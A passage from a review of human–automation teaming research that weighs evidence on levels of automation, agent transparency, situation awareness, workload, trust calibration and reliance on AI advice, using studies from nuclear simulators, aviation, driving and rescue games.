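When only humans played the game, they kept telling each other where the blocks were and how far they had got. Johnson and colleagues deliberately gave the agent no way to do this. They justify the choice by arguing that many real systems are just as opaque, and they attribute the results to raising autonomy while neglecting interdependence.

The experiment therefore shows the drawbacks of autonomy only when the agent cannot share its state. Isolating the drawbacks of autonomy itself would require a level 4 agent that announces what it is doing. A short message such as "fetching the red block" might have prevented much of the duplicated carrying. If such messages restored awareness and kept workload low, the conflict between the two would come from the design. But reading them takes attention, which might offset some of the saved effort.

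Johnson and colleagues also removed the lower-level commands as autonomy increased, to stop students from managing a capable agent step by step. A student at level 4 could therefore see less of the agent's activity and do less about it. The preference for level 3 may reflect the loss of directability at level 4 as well as the loss of observability. One student's reason, "automatic, but still have control", fits this reading.

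Similar cases occur outside the laboratory, in aviation. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) describes examples in which the cockpit automation's state or behaviour was not clear to the crew, sometimes when the automation was working as designed. The article attributes the problem to the interface, which a designer can change without making the automation less capable.

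### When the automation fails

The agent in the block game never made a mistake, so its opacity could cause trouble only during normal play. Most of the research on levels of automation deals with a different danger, that people will be unable to take over when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the best-known account of this danger, the "lumberjack effect", in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The effect is named for the idea that higher trees fall harder. On this account, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails, because the person has lost situation awareness.

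The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of these researchers published with another colleague in 2014. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, treating nonsignificant differences as ties. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings and averaged it across experiments. A correlation of 1 means the outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

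| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures measure how consistently the outcomes moved in one direction, but not by how much, because a tiny but statistically significant difference counts the same as a large one. The benefit in normal operation is well supported, but the result for situation awareness only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, and the result for workload narrowly misses it. Two experiments found that reported workload rose sharply with automation.

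The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. Here the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This fits the idea that people learn about a situation by making decisions in it. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments.

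The National Academies similarly expect AI that helps people understand events to cause the fewest out-of-the-loop problems, and AI that carries out a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, to cause the most. They also warn that intermediate levels of automation preserve more awareness than full automation, but usually not enough to overcome the problem.

The meta-analysis found a clear benefit in normal operation and the block game did not, probably because the work differed. A person supervising a reliable machine can often do without knowing what it is doing until it fails. The students in the block game needed to know which block their partner was fetching before they could choose their own, so a lack of awareness could hinder them at any moment.

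### A disputed test in a nuclear control room

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students and fairly simple tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the trade-off among licensed operating crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews used a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual.

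The predicted effects on workload and on performance during a failure did not appear. Situation awareness rose with automation, although the lumberjack model predicts that it will fall. The two researchers concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

The 2018 slides by Jamieson and Skraaning contain statistics for what appears to be the same experiment. The rise in situation awareness was on the edge of significance (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05), with a listed effect size of 0.30. The slides also list effect sizes of 0.41 for operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation and 0.20 for their ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties. These two values match partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the remaining variation that the degree of automation explains. The same calculation gives only 0.11 for situation awareness. The 0.30 may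 come from a separate test for a steady upward trend, but the overall effect appears smaller than that.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment was not a proper test. Their best argument is that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that goes down or recommends a wrong step. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working. There is no obvious reason why a system that helps crews deal with a stuck valve would make them worse at it, so the lack of harm is not surprising.

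They also question the measure of situation awareness, in which operators rated the importance of various plant parameters. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Such ratings may partly reflect general knowledge of the plant and do not show whether the crew was keeping up with events.

The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare normal operation with failure. With only eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real loss. Wickens and colleagues add that the operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems moved in the direction the model predicts, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Similarly, in the block game, people reported losing touch with the agent, but completion times showed no reliable difference. People may have made up for what they could not see, or the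 performance measures may have been too coarse to detect the harm.

Together, these objections mean that the experiment cannot refute the lumberjack effect, but evidence that the effect holds for professionals is still missing. Jamieson and Skraaning list four studies from the meta-analysis with military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots. None found a significant loss of awareness or significantly worse performance after a failure, but some did not measure both, and non-significant results are common in small samples.

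Their other control-room studies are no more conclusive. In a 2002 experiment at one of the French utility EDF's simulators, automated procedures made routine work more efficient (F(2,10) = 6.80) but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance during failures. Most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone. If each worked in all three conditions, the degrees of freedom imply only six participants.

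In an exploratory study from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators handled system failures. The researchers identified 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they were not. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the decline occurs in real work settings, which seems the fairest reading. In 2021 slides for NASA, Wickens writes that transparency can reduce the problems that come with a high degree of automation.

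### Newer tests with operators, drivers and sailors

A 2025 experiment, *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, casts doubt on whether autonomy reduces workload. Students with no experience of nuclear plants worked through an emergency procedure in a simulator. In one condition, the automation acted only when they told it to. In the other, it carried on by itself unless particular circumstances arose, and the students had to approve critical decisions.

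The more autonomous version did not reduce overall workload. Its average rating was 25 out of 100, not significantly different from 22 for the version that waited for consent. Time pressure rose significantly, from 19 to 28, probably because the students had to keep up with the machine instead of setting the pace themselves. But they responded about a fifth faster to a secondary task, which suggests that the automation left them some spare capacity.

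Whether people have any automation may affect their workload more than how much they have. Students who worked without automation in an earlier experiment rated their workload at 31, significantly higher than students whose automation waited for consent. But the earlier students worked in crews of three on a somewhat different task, so the comparison is rough.

Research on driving is also mixed. In a partly automated car, the driver must constantly supervise the steering instead of doing it. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found poorly balanced workload in these cars, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

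People may also fail to notice that they have lost track of what a machine is doing. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports on a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually. The drivers using automation also overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. The students in the block game at least knew they had lost track of the agent. Drivers who feel well informed have no reason to look for missing information, so questionnaires alone could make an opaque system look safe.

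Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload*, examined the separate effects of automation and workload in a ship simulator. They tested people's awareness several times as they navigated a coastal trading vessel along routes in the Baltic Sea. Using the autopilot reduced awareness, as did high workload, and the two effects added up. Automation can therefore lower awareness by removing the knowledge that comes from steering, but it may also raise awareness by freeing time to look around. This could help explain why some studies find that awareness rises with automation and others find that it falls.

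### A robot that did not wait for orders

In some teams, greater autonomy seems to help. Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, asked ten students to explore an imaginary planet with a simulated robot. Each student measured rocks, while the robot had to find a place with good reception and transmit the results before time ran out. Neither could do the other's job, and they communicated in spoken English. In one condition the robot acted only on command, and in the other it could look for a transmission point and start transmitting on its own.

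The autonomous robot chose between its goals by giving each one a priority, equal to its importance multiplied by its urgency. Urgency rose in a straight line from a minimum when the goal was created to a maximum at the deadline:

urgency = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (time elapsed ÷ time allowed)

Obeying commands had the same priority throughout a run, while finding a transmission point and transmitting the data rose in priority until they overtook it. The robot therefore obeyed commands early in a run, but near the deadline it could put the mission first.

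The students accepted this behaviour, found the autonomous robot easier to interact with and saw it more as a team member. Schermerhorn and Scheutz also found evidence that the robot's autonomy reduced the students' mental load. The result is modest, with only ten participants, but it shows that people do not always resent an agent that takes over decisions.

The division of work probably helped, because hidden activity causes fewer problems when a teammate's next decision doesn't depend on it. A student measuring rocks did not need to know where the robot was searching for a signal, as long as the data went out in time. In the block game, by contrast, the agent's choice of block determined what its partner should do next.

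Schuster and Jentsch (2013) propose in *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams* that closer interdependence could also protect awareness. If a person and a robot watch different rooms in the same building, exchanging information helps both with their own work, because what one sees affects what the other should look for. If they watch separate buildings, talking to the robot is an interruption that the person will tend to avoid. Schuster and Jentsch therefore expect high autonomy to damage awareness mainly when the two jobs have little to do with each other.

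The proposal comes with no original data, and the block game suggests that it needs a condition. Either player could find and deliver any block, but they shared one delivery order, so they had to coordinate to avoid duplicating work. Awareness still fell as the agent's autonomy rose. Interdependence gave the students a reason to want information from the agent, but the agent had no way to provide it.

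## What showing more information costs in attention

An obvious fix for a silent agent is to have it report what it is doing. If the search robot announces each room before it enters, the firefighter no longer has to guess where it is going. But she has to notice each message, read it and work out what it means for her own plans, and meanwhile she isn't watching the building or talking to her crew.

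Whether the firefighter can better anticipate the robot depends on how the effort of reading its messages compares with the effort they save her. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* describes both possibilities. A robot that gives the cause of a problem on the road spares people from guessing, while long descriptions and complicated animations take extra effort to process. More information can even make the firefighter's predictions worse, because she may miss the robot turning round while reading about its last decision, or misread an ambiguous message and plan for the wrong move.

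### Current plans, reasons and projections

Many experimenters decide what to display using the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It applies Endsley's three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and projecting) to what a person needs to know about an agent. The examples in the table are for the search robot.

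| Level | What the agent discloses | Example | Property it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | It is in the hallway and will search the kitchen next | Observability, and predictability where it includes plans |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the opportunities and constraints it sees around it | It chose the kitchen because its sensors detected two people there | Explainability |
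| 3 | Projected outcomes and uncertainty | It expects to finish in two minutes but may lack the battery for the basement | Predictability |

The levels do not match the properties exactly. The National Academies count planned actions, their likely consequences and the system's ability to handle upcoming events as information that supports predictability. A level 1 display that includes the robot's next move can therefore make the robot fairly predictable. Uncertainty differs from the rest of level 3 because it helps the firefighter judge how far to rely on a projection and whether she needs a backup plan.

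Experimenters usually add each level to the ones below it. All 17 experiments in a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, compared less disclosure with more in this way. A level 3 display therefore differs from a level 1 display in both the kind and the amount of information. If it performs badly, the projections may be unhelpful or the screen may be too full. These comparisons also don't show whether a projection without the reasons behind it would work better than all three levels together, which a designer with a small screen would most like to know.

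### Watching one vehicle

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the model with 45 college students. Each student played a soldier who keeps the squad informed, watching an icon of an unmanned ground vehicle move along a path and answering questions about its activities. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. A second group also saw which areas would help or hinder the vehicle, as a guide to its reasoning. The third group saw all of this plus the vehicle's projected status and its uncertainty.

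Awareness and workload did not differ significantly between the groups, although Boyce and colleagues had expected both to rise with each addition. Trust rose during the experiment only among students who saw status and reasoning without projections. The workload result is weak evidence that extra information adds no workload, because an experiment with groups averaging 15 people could reliably detect only a large difference. The students' job was to follow the display, so the experiment also could not show what happens when reading about the vehicle competes with other work.

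Mercado and colleagues found clearer benefits in a 2016 study in which people had to accept or reject an agent's plans for using several unmanned vehicles. According to figures reproduced by the National Academies, showing the agent's reasoning increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty increased them by a further 2% and 14%, respectively. Perceived workload did not rise. The extra information helped people with a decision they already had to make, whereas the students watching the single vehicle had no proposal to judge.

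### When an extra detail encouraged complacency

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated environment while also looking for targets. Their screen had seven windows, including a map, two message windows and four camera feeds. When there was a possible problem on the convoy's route, an agent called RoboLeader could recommend a different route, which the participant had to accept or reject. Some recommendations were wrong, and Wright and colleagues treated the number of wrong ones a participant accepted as a sign of complacency.

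In each of two experiments, separate groups had one of three levels of access to the agent's reasoning. In one experiment, participants had information only about the route they were already on. Access to the agent's reasons made them less complacent, but further information that created ambiguity encouraged complacency again. Their performance fell, and their trust became a poorer match for how much the agent deserved.

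In the other experiment, participants had information about both the current route and the suggested alternative. Access to the agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and individual differences seemed to matter more.

One likely explanation is that people who knew nothing about the alternative route had only the agent's reasons to judge it by. They could check a clear reason, but an ambiguous detail gave them more to interpret without helping them decide. They still had targets to find, so accepting the recommendation was the easiest way to finish. People who could see what was on both routes could compare them without relying on the agent.

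The amount of information cannot fully explain the problem, because the participants with information about both routes had more on their screens. Wright and colleagues suggest that extra information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from confusing information about the agent. Before removing a message that people misread, a designer could therefore check whether those people lack the facts they need to interpret it.

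### How often workload and response time rise

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, selected from 1,714 search results in three databases, that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Workload rose with transparency in only two. In one, participants' gaze rested longer on the displays. In the other, the increase came mainly from higher ratings of physical demand, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading. The others that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

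The results for response time are more mixed. Among experiments where people responded to an agent's proposals, more transparency sped up responses in two, slowed them in one and made no difference in another. In three experiments, it also helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones. No experiment found that it made decisions less accurate.

These counts make a general workload penalty unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one. Some of the experiments had as few as ten participants, so those that found no significant increase may have been too small to detect one. Twelve of the 17 used students or other people without expertise in the work. Van de Merwe and colleagues also found no experiment that tested the coactive model of observability, predictability and directability, so the evidence comes from displays based on other principles.

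Other reviews mostly agree about workload, though they draw on some of the same experiments. DST Group, the Australian defence department's research organisation, looked at five studies and found that showing more information had no apparent effect on response time or rated workload. Only one study measured situation awareness, which improved when people saw the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also included uncertainty. DST Group took the findings as a sign that too much information may overwhelm people. Mercado and colleagues found that showing uncertainty helped people reject bad plans, so its value probably depends on whether people have a decision to make with it.

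There is less agreement about whether transparency improves performance. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that it improves task performance on average. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) is more favourable. It cites a newer meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), and narrative reviews as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without taking more time or increasing perceived workload. The two positions are compatible if transparency helps people judge advice but does little for other kinds of performance.

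### Faster decisions and less checking

In the 2024 paper's own experiment, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles in each of 200 missions, after seeing a recommendation that was right 75% of the time. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, allowing for conditions such as rain. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the software gave to each factor. The high-transparency display also showed the software's calculations and which vehicle it rated better on each factor.

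With high transparency, students made correct decisions faster and rated their workload slightly lower, by 0.16 to 0.20 standard deviations. They also accepted more of the software's correct recommendations, but they were no better at rejecting wrong ones, even though they could have found the software's mistakes in the display.

The students may have saved time because the display did some of the comparison for them, or because it looked convincing enough that they checked less. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* provides some support for the second explanation. Participants in a similar task could verify the advice with a calculator, but incurred a small penalty for doing so. With more transparency, accuracy and workload did not change, but participants verified less often and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. Faster responses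 are a benefit only if people still catch the errors that matter.

The 2024 experiment separately tested confidence information by showing half of the students whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. Overall, this made no difference to their accuracy, decision time or workload. Within the group that saw it, however, low-confidence advice led to slower decisions and higher workload ratings. These students rejected more wrong recommendations and also more correct ones. The information shifted effort towards doubtful cases, as a designer would want, but did not make students better at telling good advice from bad.

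Workload also fell in a non-military task. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied people using software that searches for good settings. Their ratings of mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100 once they had explanations written as rules, and by a similar amount with visual ones. Every group eventually received explanations, so practice may account for some of the drop.

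### Putting the information where people already look

The same facts can require more or less attention depending on where they appear. The best evidence comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which reports three experiments with licensed operators in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Van de Merwe and colleagues include it in their review.

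In two of the experiments, operators received more information about the automation of individual plant components. Much of it appeared next to those components on the operators' existing displays, while additional screens gave more detail and some messages were spoken. Operators rated their workload lower, responded faster to problems and noticed more deviations in the plant. Situation awareness improved only when the spoken messages included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

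In the remaining experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed its past and current activities. Rated workload did not change, but operators detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often than when they had only the plant's readings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators lacked the capacity to monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

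This is the review's clearest case of disclosure harming performance. The operators did not feel busier, so a workload questionnaire would not have revealed the harm. They may have spent the same total effort but directed more of it at the agent. The experiments differ in both the type of automation and the placement of the information, so the separate screens may not be the only cause. A direct test would give operators the same facts about the same agent, either on a separate screen or within the plant display.

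Designers can also reduce how much interpretation a display requires. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) concludes that high-level indicators, which summarise what a robot's data mean, can reduce workload and help people react faster when they need to change its level of autonomy. For the firefighter, a single mark showing that a corridor is becoming impassable would probably be more useful than separate readings for heat, smoke and wheel slip. The designer has to choose the summary well, because the firefighter can't easily recover what it leaves out.

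### A disputed result with Army aviators

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a report by the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, recommends opaque displays for demanding flight operations, with more information available on request. An earlier literature review from the laboratory had called transparency in automation interfaces crucial.

In the experiment, 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours did four computer tasks at once: responding to warning lights, changing radio settings, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. Software estimated their workload and could take over a task when the estimate became too high or hand it back when it became too low. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds for handoffs. With the opaque display, aviators saw only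 the switches for the automation. In half of the sessions the software suggested each handoff and the aviator decided, and in the other half the software made the handoffs itself. Every aviator completed a ten-minute session under each of the four combinations.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and reduced situation awareness. Their combined workload measure, which merges ratings, physiological readings and task scores, differed significantly between the displays (p = 0.002), but the averages they publish for the individual measures do not support their conclusion. The table below averages those figures across the two kinds of handoff and flips the performance scores back to their usual direction, so that higher is better.

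| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Efficiency at doing several tasks at once | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Questions about the current situation's meaning (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Questions about what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Rated workload was almost identical with the transparent and opaque displays. Aviators were more efficient and responded better to the lights with the transparent display, although the report describes both as worse. They also did much better on questions about the future with the transparent display, but the report attributes the better scores to the opaque one. Only the transparent display's lower scores for understanding the current situation fit the report's conclusion. All these differences except the one in workload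 were statistically significant.

Either the published averages or the written interpretation must be wrong. The conflict may come from how Vogl and colleagues combined the measures. They reversed the performance scores so that higher values meant more workload, then condensed ten measures into a smaller set of components. The sign of such a component is arbitrary, so a researcher can easily read a combined result backwards.

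If the averages are correct, the experiment suggests that disclosure helped aviators anticipate what would happen next but made them less aware of the current situation. Even then, it would provide little evidence about the predictability of the automation, since one of the questions about the future, for example, was how long it would be until the next workload prompt. The transparent panel also let aviators adjust how the software made its decisions, so it changed their control as well as their information. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the report is weak support for hiding information from pilots.

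### Miller's case against full transparency

Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that the usual goal of transparency makes no sense if designers take it literally. In most circumstances, people cannot be aware of everything their automation is doing, and why, and still save any mental work. The argument amounts to a subtraction:

net saving = effort of doing the task − effort of handing it over − effort of following the agent

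Suppose the firefighter lets the robot choose its route but then studies every sensor reading and every route it rejected. She is then doing most of the thinking that choosing the route herself would take. The last term grows until letting the robot choose saves her little or nothing compared with steering it herself.

The experiments that found better performance without higher workload tested only partial disclosure, so they don't contradict Miller's argument. The students choosing between vehicles, for instance, saw the results of a few calculations on three factors. They also had to compare the vehicles whether or not the software displayed these results, so the display could save them some effort. Miller's argument concerns people who delegate a task so they can stop thinking about it. For them, following the agent adds effort.

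There is less evidence about that situation. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no clear pattern in experiments where people only monitored an agent, and just one of those experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together. The nuclear operators supervising the plant-wide agent come closer to Miller's case, and they noticed less about the plant when they had more information about the agent. The aviators also had work of their own, and their workload ratings did not rise, but their extra panel disclosed only a few facts about the automation. These results show that added disclosure does not always increase workload. They do not refute Miller's claim, because nobody in these experiments tried to follow everything.

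Miller proposes that disclosure should follow from delegation, the instructions a person gives when handing over a task. If the firefighter tells the robot to search the ground floor, starting with the kitchen, she already knows its goal and next move, so she can predict what it will do without reading a message. The robot can then report only when it finds someone, finishes, or cannot follow the plan.

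This approach also explains why the best amount of disclosure changes with autonomy. In the block-delivery game, students needed a report of the agent's target colour only at the highest level of autonomy, where they no longer chose it. A designer who lets an agent make another decision therefore has to ask whether anyone else's plans depend on the result. If they do, the agent needs to announce that decision, but not all the others.

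Departures from the plan deserve particular attention because the person will otherwise keep relying on an outdated expectation. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) found that people's trust fell when a robot deviated unexpectedly and disclosed little, but stayed stable when the robot was more transparent. This suggests that a report at the moment of deviation reaches people when they need it, although stable trust does not prove that they could anticipate the robot or were right to trust it.

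Explaining a system before or after a task can also reduce the attention it demands during the task. According to the National Academies, Miller argued in 2021 that people in demanding military work will be too busy to evaluate an AI system as it acts. They would instead use training and planning to learn how it works, or review its decisions afterwards. The firefighter could then learn the robot's search rules before a fire, but during the fire she would still need updates on where the robot is and whether a floor has just collapsed.

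Reporting by exception works only if the robot recognises that something has gone wrong. A robot that mistakes the living room for the kitchen will report that it is following the plan, and a firefighter who sees only exceptions will have no reason to doubt it. She needs independent evidence, such as the robot's position on a map, even when everything appears normal. Checking the map takes some of the attention that delegation was supposed to free, and how often she should check depends on how reliably the robot detects its own mistakes.

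## What explanations do to understanding and reliance

Suppose the search robot heads for the kitchen and explains that its sensors have detected two people there. The explanation may help the firefighter understand the robot better. If it always goes where it detects people, she can work out what it will do when it detects someone in the basement. The explanation may also make her more confident in the robot, whether or not that confidence is justified, and it takes a few seconds of attention away from her own work.

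Explanations make a robot more predictable only when they improve a person's mental model of it, but they can also add confidence that feels like understanding. Verhagen suggests ways to measure both. An experimenter can measure confidence by asking people to rate the statement "I feel like I can predict the system's next action", and understanding by pausing the task and asking which room the robot will search next. Someone who agrees strongly with the statement but names the wrong room has gained confidence without understanding.

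An explanation's content determines whether it makes the robot easier to correct. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) groups explanations by whether they cover what a system did, why it did it, or what it will do next. The last group includes what would have led to a different outcome. Knowing that the robot detected people in the kitchen doesn't help the firefighter send it to the basement, but if she knows it ruled out the basement because of a low battery, she can change the battery first. She also needs a control that works, as IHMC's operator found with the early grasping scripts.

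### Reasons in a rescue game

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The Influence of Interdependence and a Transparent or Explainable Communication Style*, tested whether giving reasons adds anything to disclosing information alone. In their experiment, 72 people each worked with a software robot called RescueBot in a simulated disaster area. Each pair had ten minutes to find eight injured people and animals and deliver them in a set order.

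RescueBot behaved the same way for everyone, but its messages differed between four groups of 18. A silent version sent only requests for help. A transparent version also reported what it knew and was doing, such as moving to a certain area. An explainable version added reasons, for example that the area was the closest one not yet searched. An adaptive version gave most reasons only once, and in the last five minutes it sent only the most important messages.

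Everyone played two rounds. In the low-interdependence round, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and a separate place to deliver them. In the high-interdependence round, they shared one sequence of eight victims. The robot also needed help in that round, because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls.

The researchers paused each round twice to ask eight questions about the robot, such as where it was and which areas it had searched. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

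| RescueBot's version | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

Most questions had five possible answers, so guessing would score about 20%. In the low-interdependence round, people with the silent robot knew almost nothing about it. The other three versions all raised awareness significantly. The differences among them were small, so most of the gain came from disclosure, and reasons added little.

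In the high-interdependence round, only the explainable robot produced significantly better awareness than the silent one. It is plausible that giving reasons improves awareness more than disclosure alone, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Awareness averaged 71% with reasons and 59% with disclosure alone. The published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of roughly 0.03 for this comparison on its own, but the difference is not significant after correction for comparing the four groups in pairs.

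The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. In the high-interdependence round, two of the eight questions were about which victims RescueBot could not carry or identify, and RescueBot stated exactly these limits when explaining why it requested help. Only one question, in the low-interdependence round, was about what the robot would do next, so the awareness scores are weak evidence about predictability.

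People trusted the robot more and felt they understood it better when it reported its actions, but adding reasons produced no further significant gain. Neither workload nor team performance differed between the four versions. Across both rounds, people with higher awareness tended to be in better-performing teams. When interdependence was high, each extra point of awareness was associated with about 0.27 more points of performance. If higher awareness causes better performance, a 12-point gain in awareness would raise performance by about three points, a difference that could easily go undetected with groups of 18.

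The robot's reasons did seem to affect who did the work. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman measured reliance as the share of victims that the person found first but left for the robot to rescue. Reliance was higher with the explainable and adaptive robots than with the silent one, and higher with the adaptive robot than with the transparent one. They suggest that the cause may be one message, in which RescueBot said it was moving to an area to pick up a particular victim. A person who read this could leave that victim to the robot and do something else.

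That reason also reveals the robot's next action. Many designers would count it as transparency, so the better coordination may come from disclosing the plan rather than explaining it. RescueBot never dropped or misidentified a victim, so relying on it was safe. The experiment can't show whether people would have relied just as much on a robot that was about to fail.

Interdependence had a larger effect on awareness than the reasons did. Awareness was higher in the high-interdependence round with every version of the robot, even the silent one. This fits Schuster and Jentsch's proposal that people keep better track of a robot when their own work depends on it. But the questions differed between the rounds, and the silent robot's requests for help revealed some information. With higher interdependence, workload rose from 34.5 to 39.4 out of 100, while trust, reliance and team performance fell.

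### Trust after a wrong forecast

If depending on a robot makes people watch it more closely, it might also help them calibrate their trust, which means adjusting it to match how trustworthy the robot is. *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* (Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 80 people in a similar rescue game.

Heavy rain hit the simulated area three times. Before each storm, RescueBot advised the player to take shelter or to carry on. Anyone caught outside lost ten points and could not move until the rain stopped. Only the robot's second forecast was wrong, and afterwards it explained the error and apologised. Players rated their trust after each storm.

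Everyone received the same messages, so the experiment tested forms of teamwork, not explanations. The correlation in the table measures how closely trust followed the robot's running accuracy, which was 100%, then 50%, then 67%. The last column is derived from the published reliance rates.

| How the team worked | Trust after each storm (1 to 5) | Correlation with accuracy | Players who rejected the wrong advice |
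|---|---|---|---|
| Either could do everything alone | 3.91, 3.24, 3.69 | 0.42 | 8 of 20 |
| Each had a separate kind of work | 3.87, 3.31, 3.64 | 0.40 | 5 of 20 |
| Acting together was optional but faster | 4.19, 3.13, 3.53 | 0.60 | 5 of 20 |
| They had to act together | 4.14, 3.01, 3.73 | 0.69 | 2 of 20 |

Trust fell after the wrong forecast in every kind of team and then partly recovered. It stayed significantly below its starting level only in teams where the person and robot acted together. Verhagen and colleagues interpret this and the higher correlations as a sign of more accurate calibration.

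The evidence for that conclusion is limited. A high correlation shows that trust moved in the right direction, but trust could still have been too high or too low. Each correlation pools 60 ratings from only 20 people, and the paper reports no test of whether the four correlations differ from each other. Average trust did not differ significantly between the teams at any of the three points. The paper acknowledges that three ratings are a coarse record of how trust develops and that real teams usually mix these ways of working.

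The players' behavior fits the calibration account less well. The teams whose trust followed accuracy most closely had the fewest people who rejected the wrong advice, although the difference between teams was not significant. Players could not check the forecast, so unsurprisingly 60 of the 80 followed it. More surprisingly, 68 followed the third forecast, up from 58 for the first, even though their trust had fallen. They had probably learned how harmful a storm is, and sheltering was the cautious choice. A drop in rated trust therefore doesn't mean that people will rely on the robot less.

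### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Studies of advice-taking measure reliance more directly, because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong and can count how often people accept them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online for an influential early experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them recommendations.

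The main comparison was between people who saw each recommendation with the AI's confidence and people who also saw an explanation. The explanation was a short written argument for the test questions, and for the reviews it was highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% with highlighted words as well. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement on any of the three tasks.

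The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and test questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An example with invented numbers shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide here. Suppose the search robot makes 100 recommendations about whether a room is safe to enter, 80 of them right, and the firefighter does the opposite whenever she rejects one.

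| Invented figures | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Correct final decisions | 74 | 80 |

The explanations lead to six more correct decisions, but they do not help the firefighter tell good advice from bad. She accepts 10 percentage points more of each. The gain comes entirely from deferring more often to a robot that is usually right. If the robot were right only half the time, the same shift would gain nothing. The explanations also prevent eight mistaken rejections but add two mistaken acceptances, so they do more harm than good if a mistaken acceptance is more than four times as bad as a mistaken rejection.

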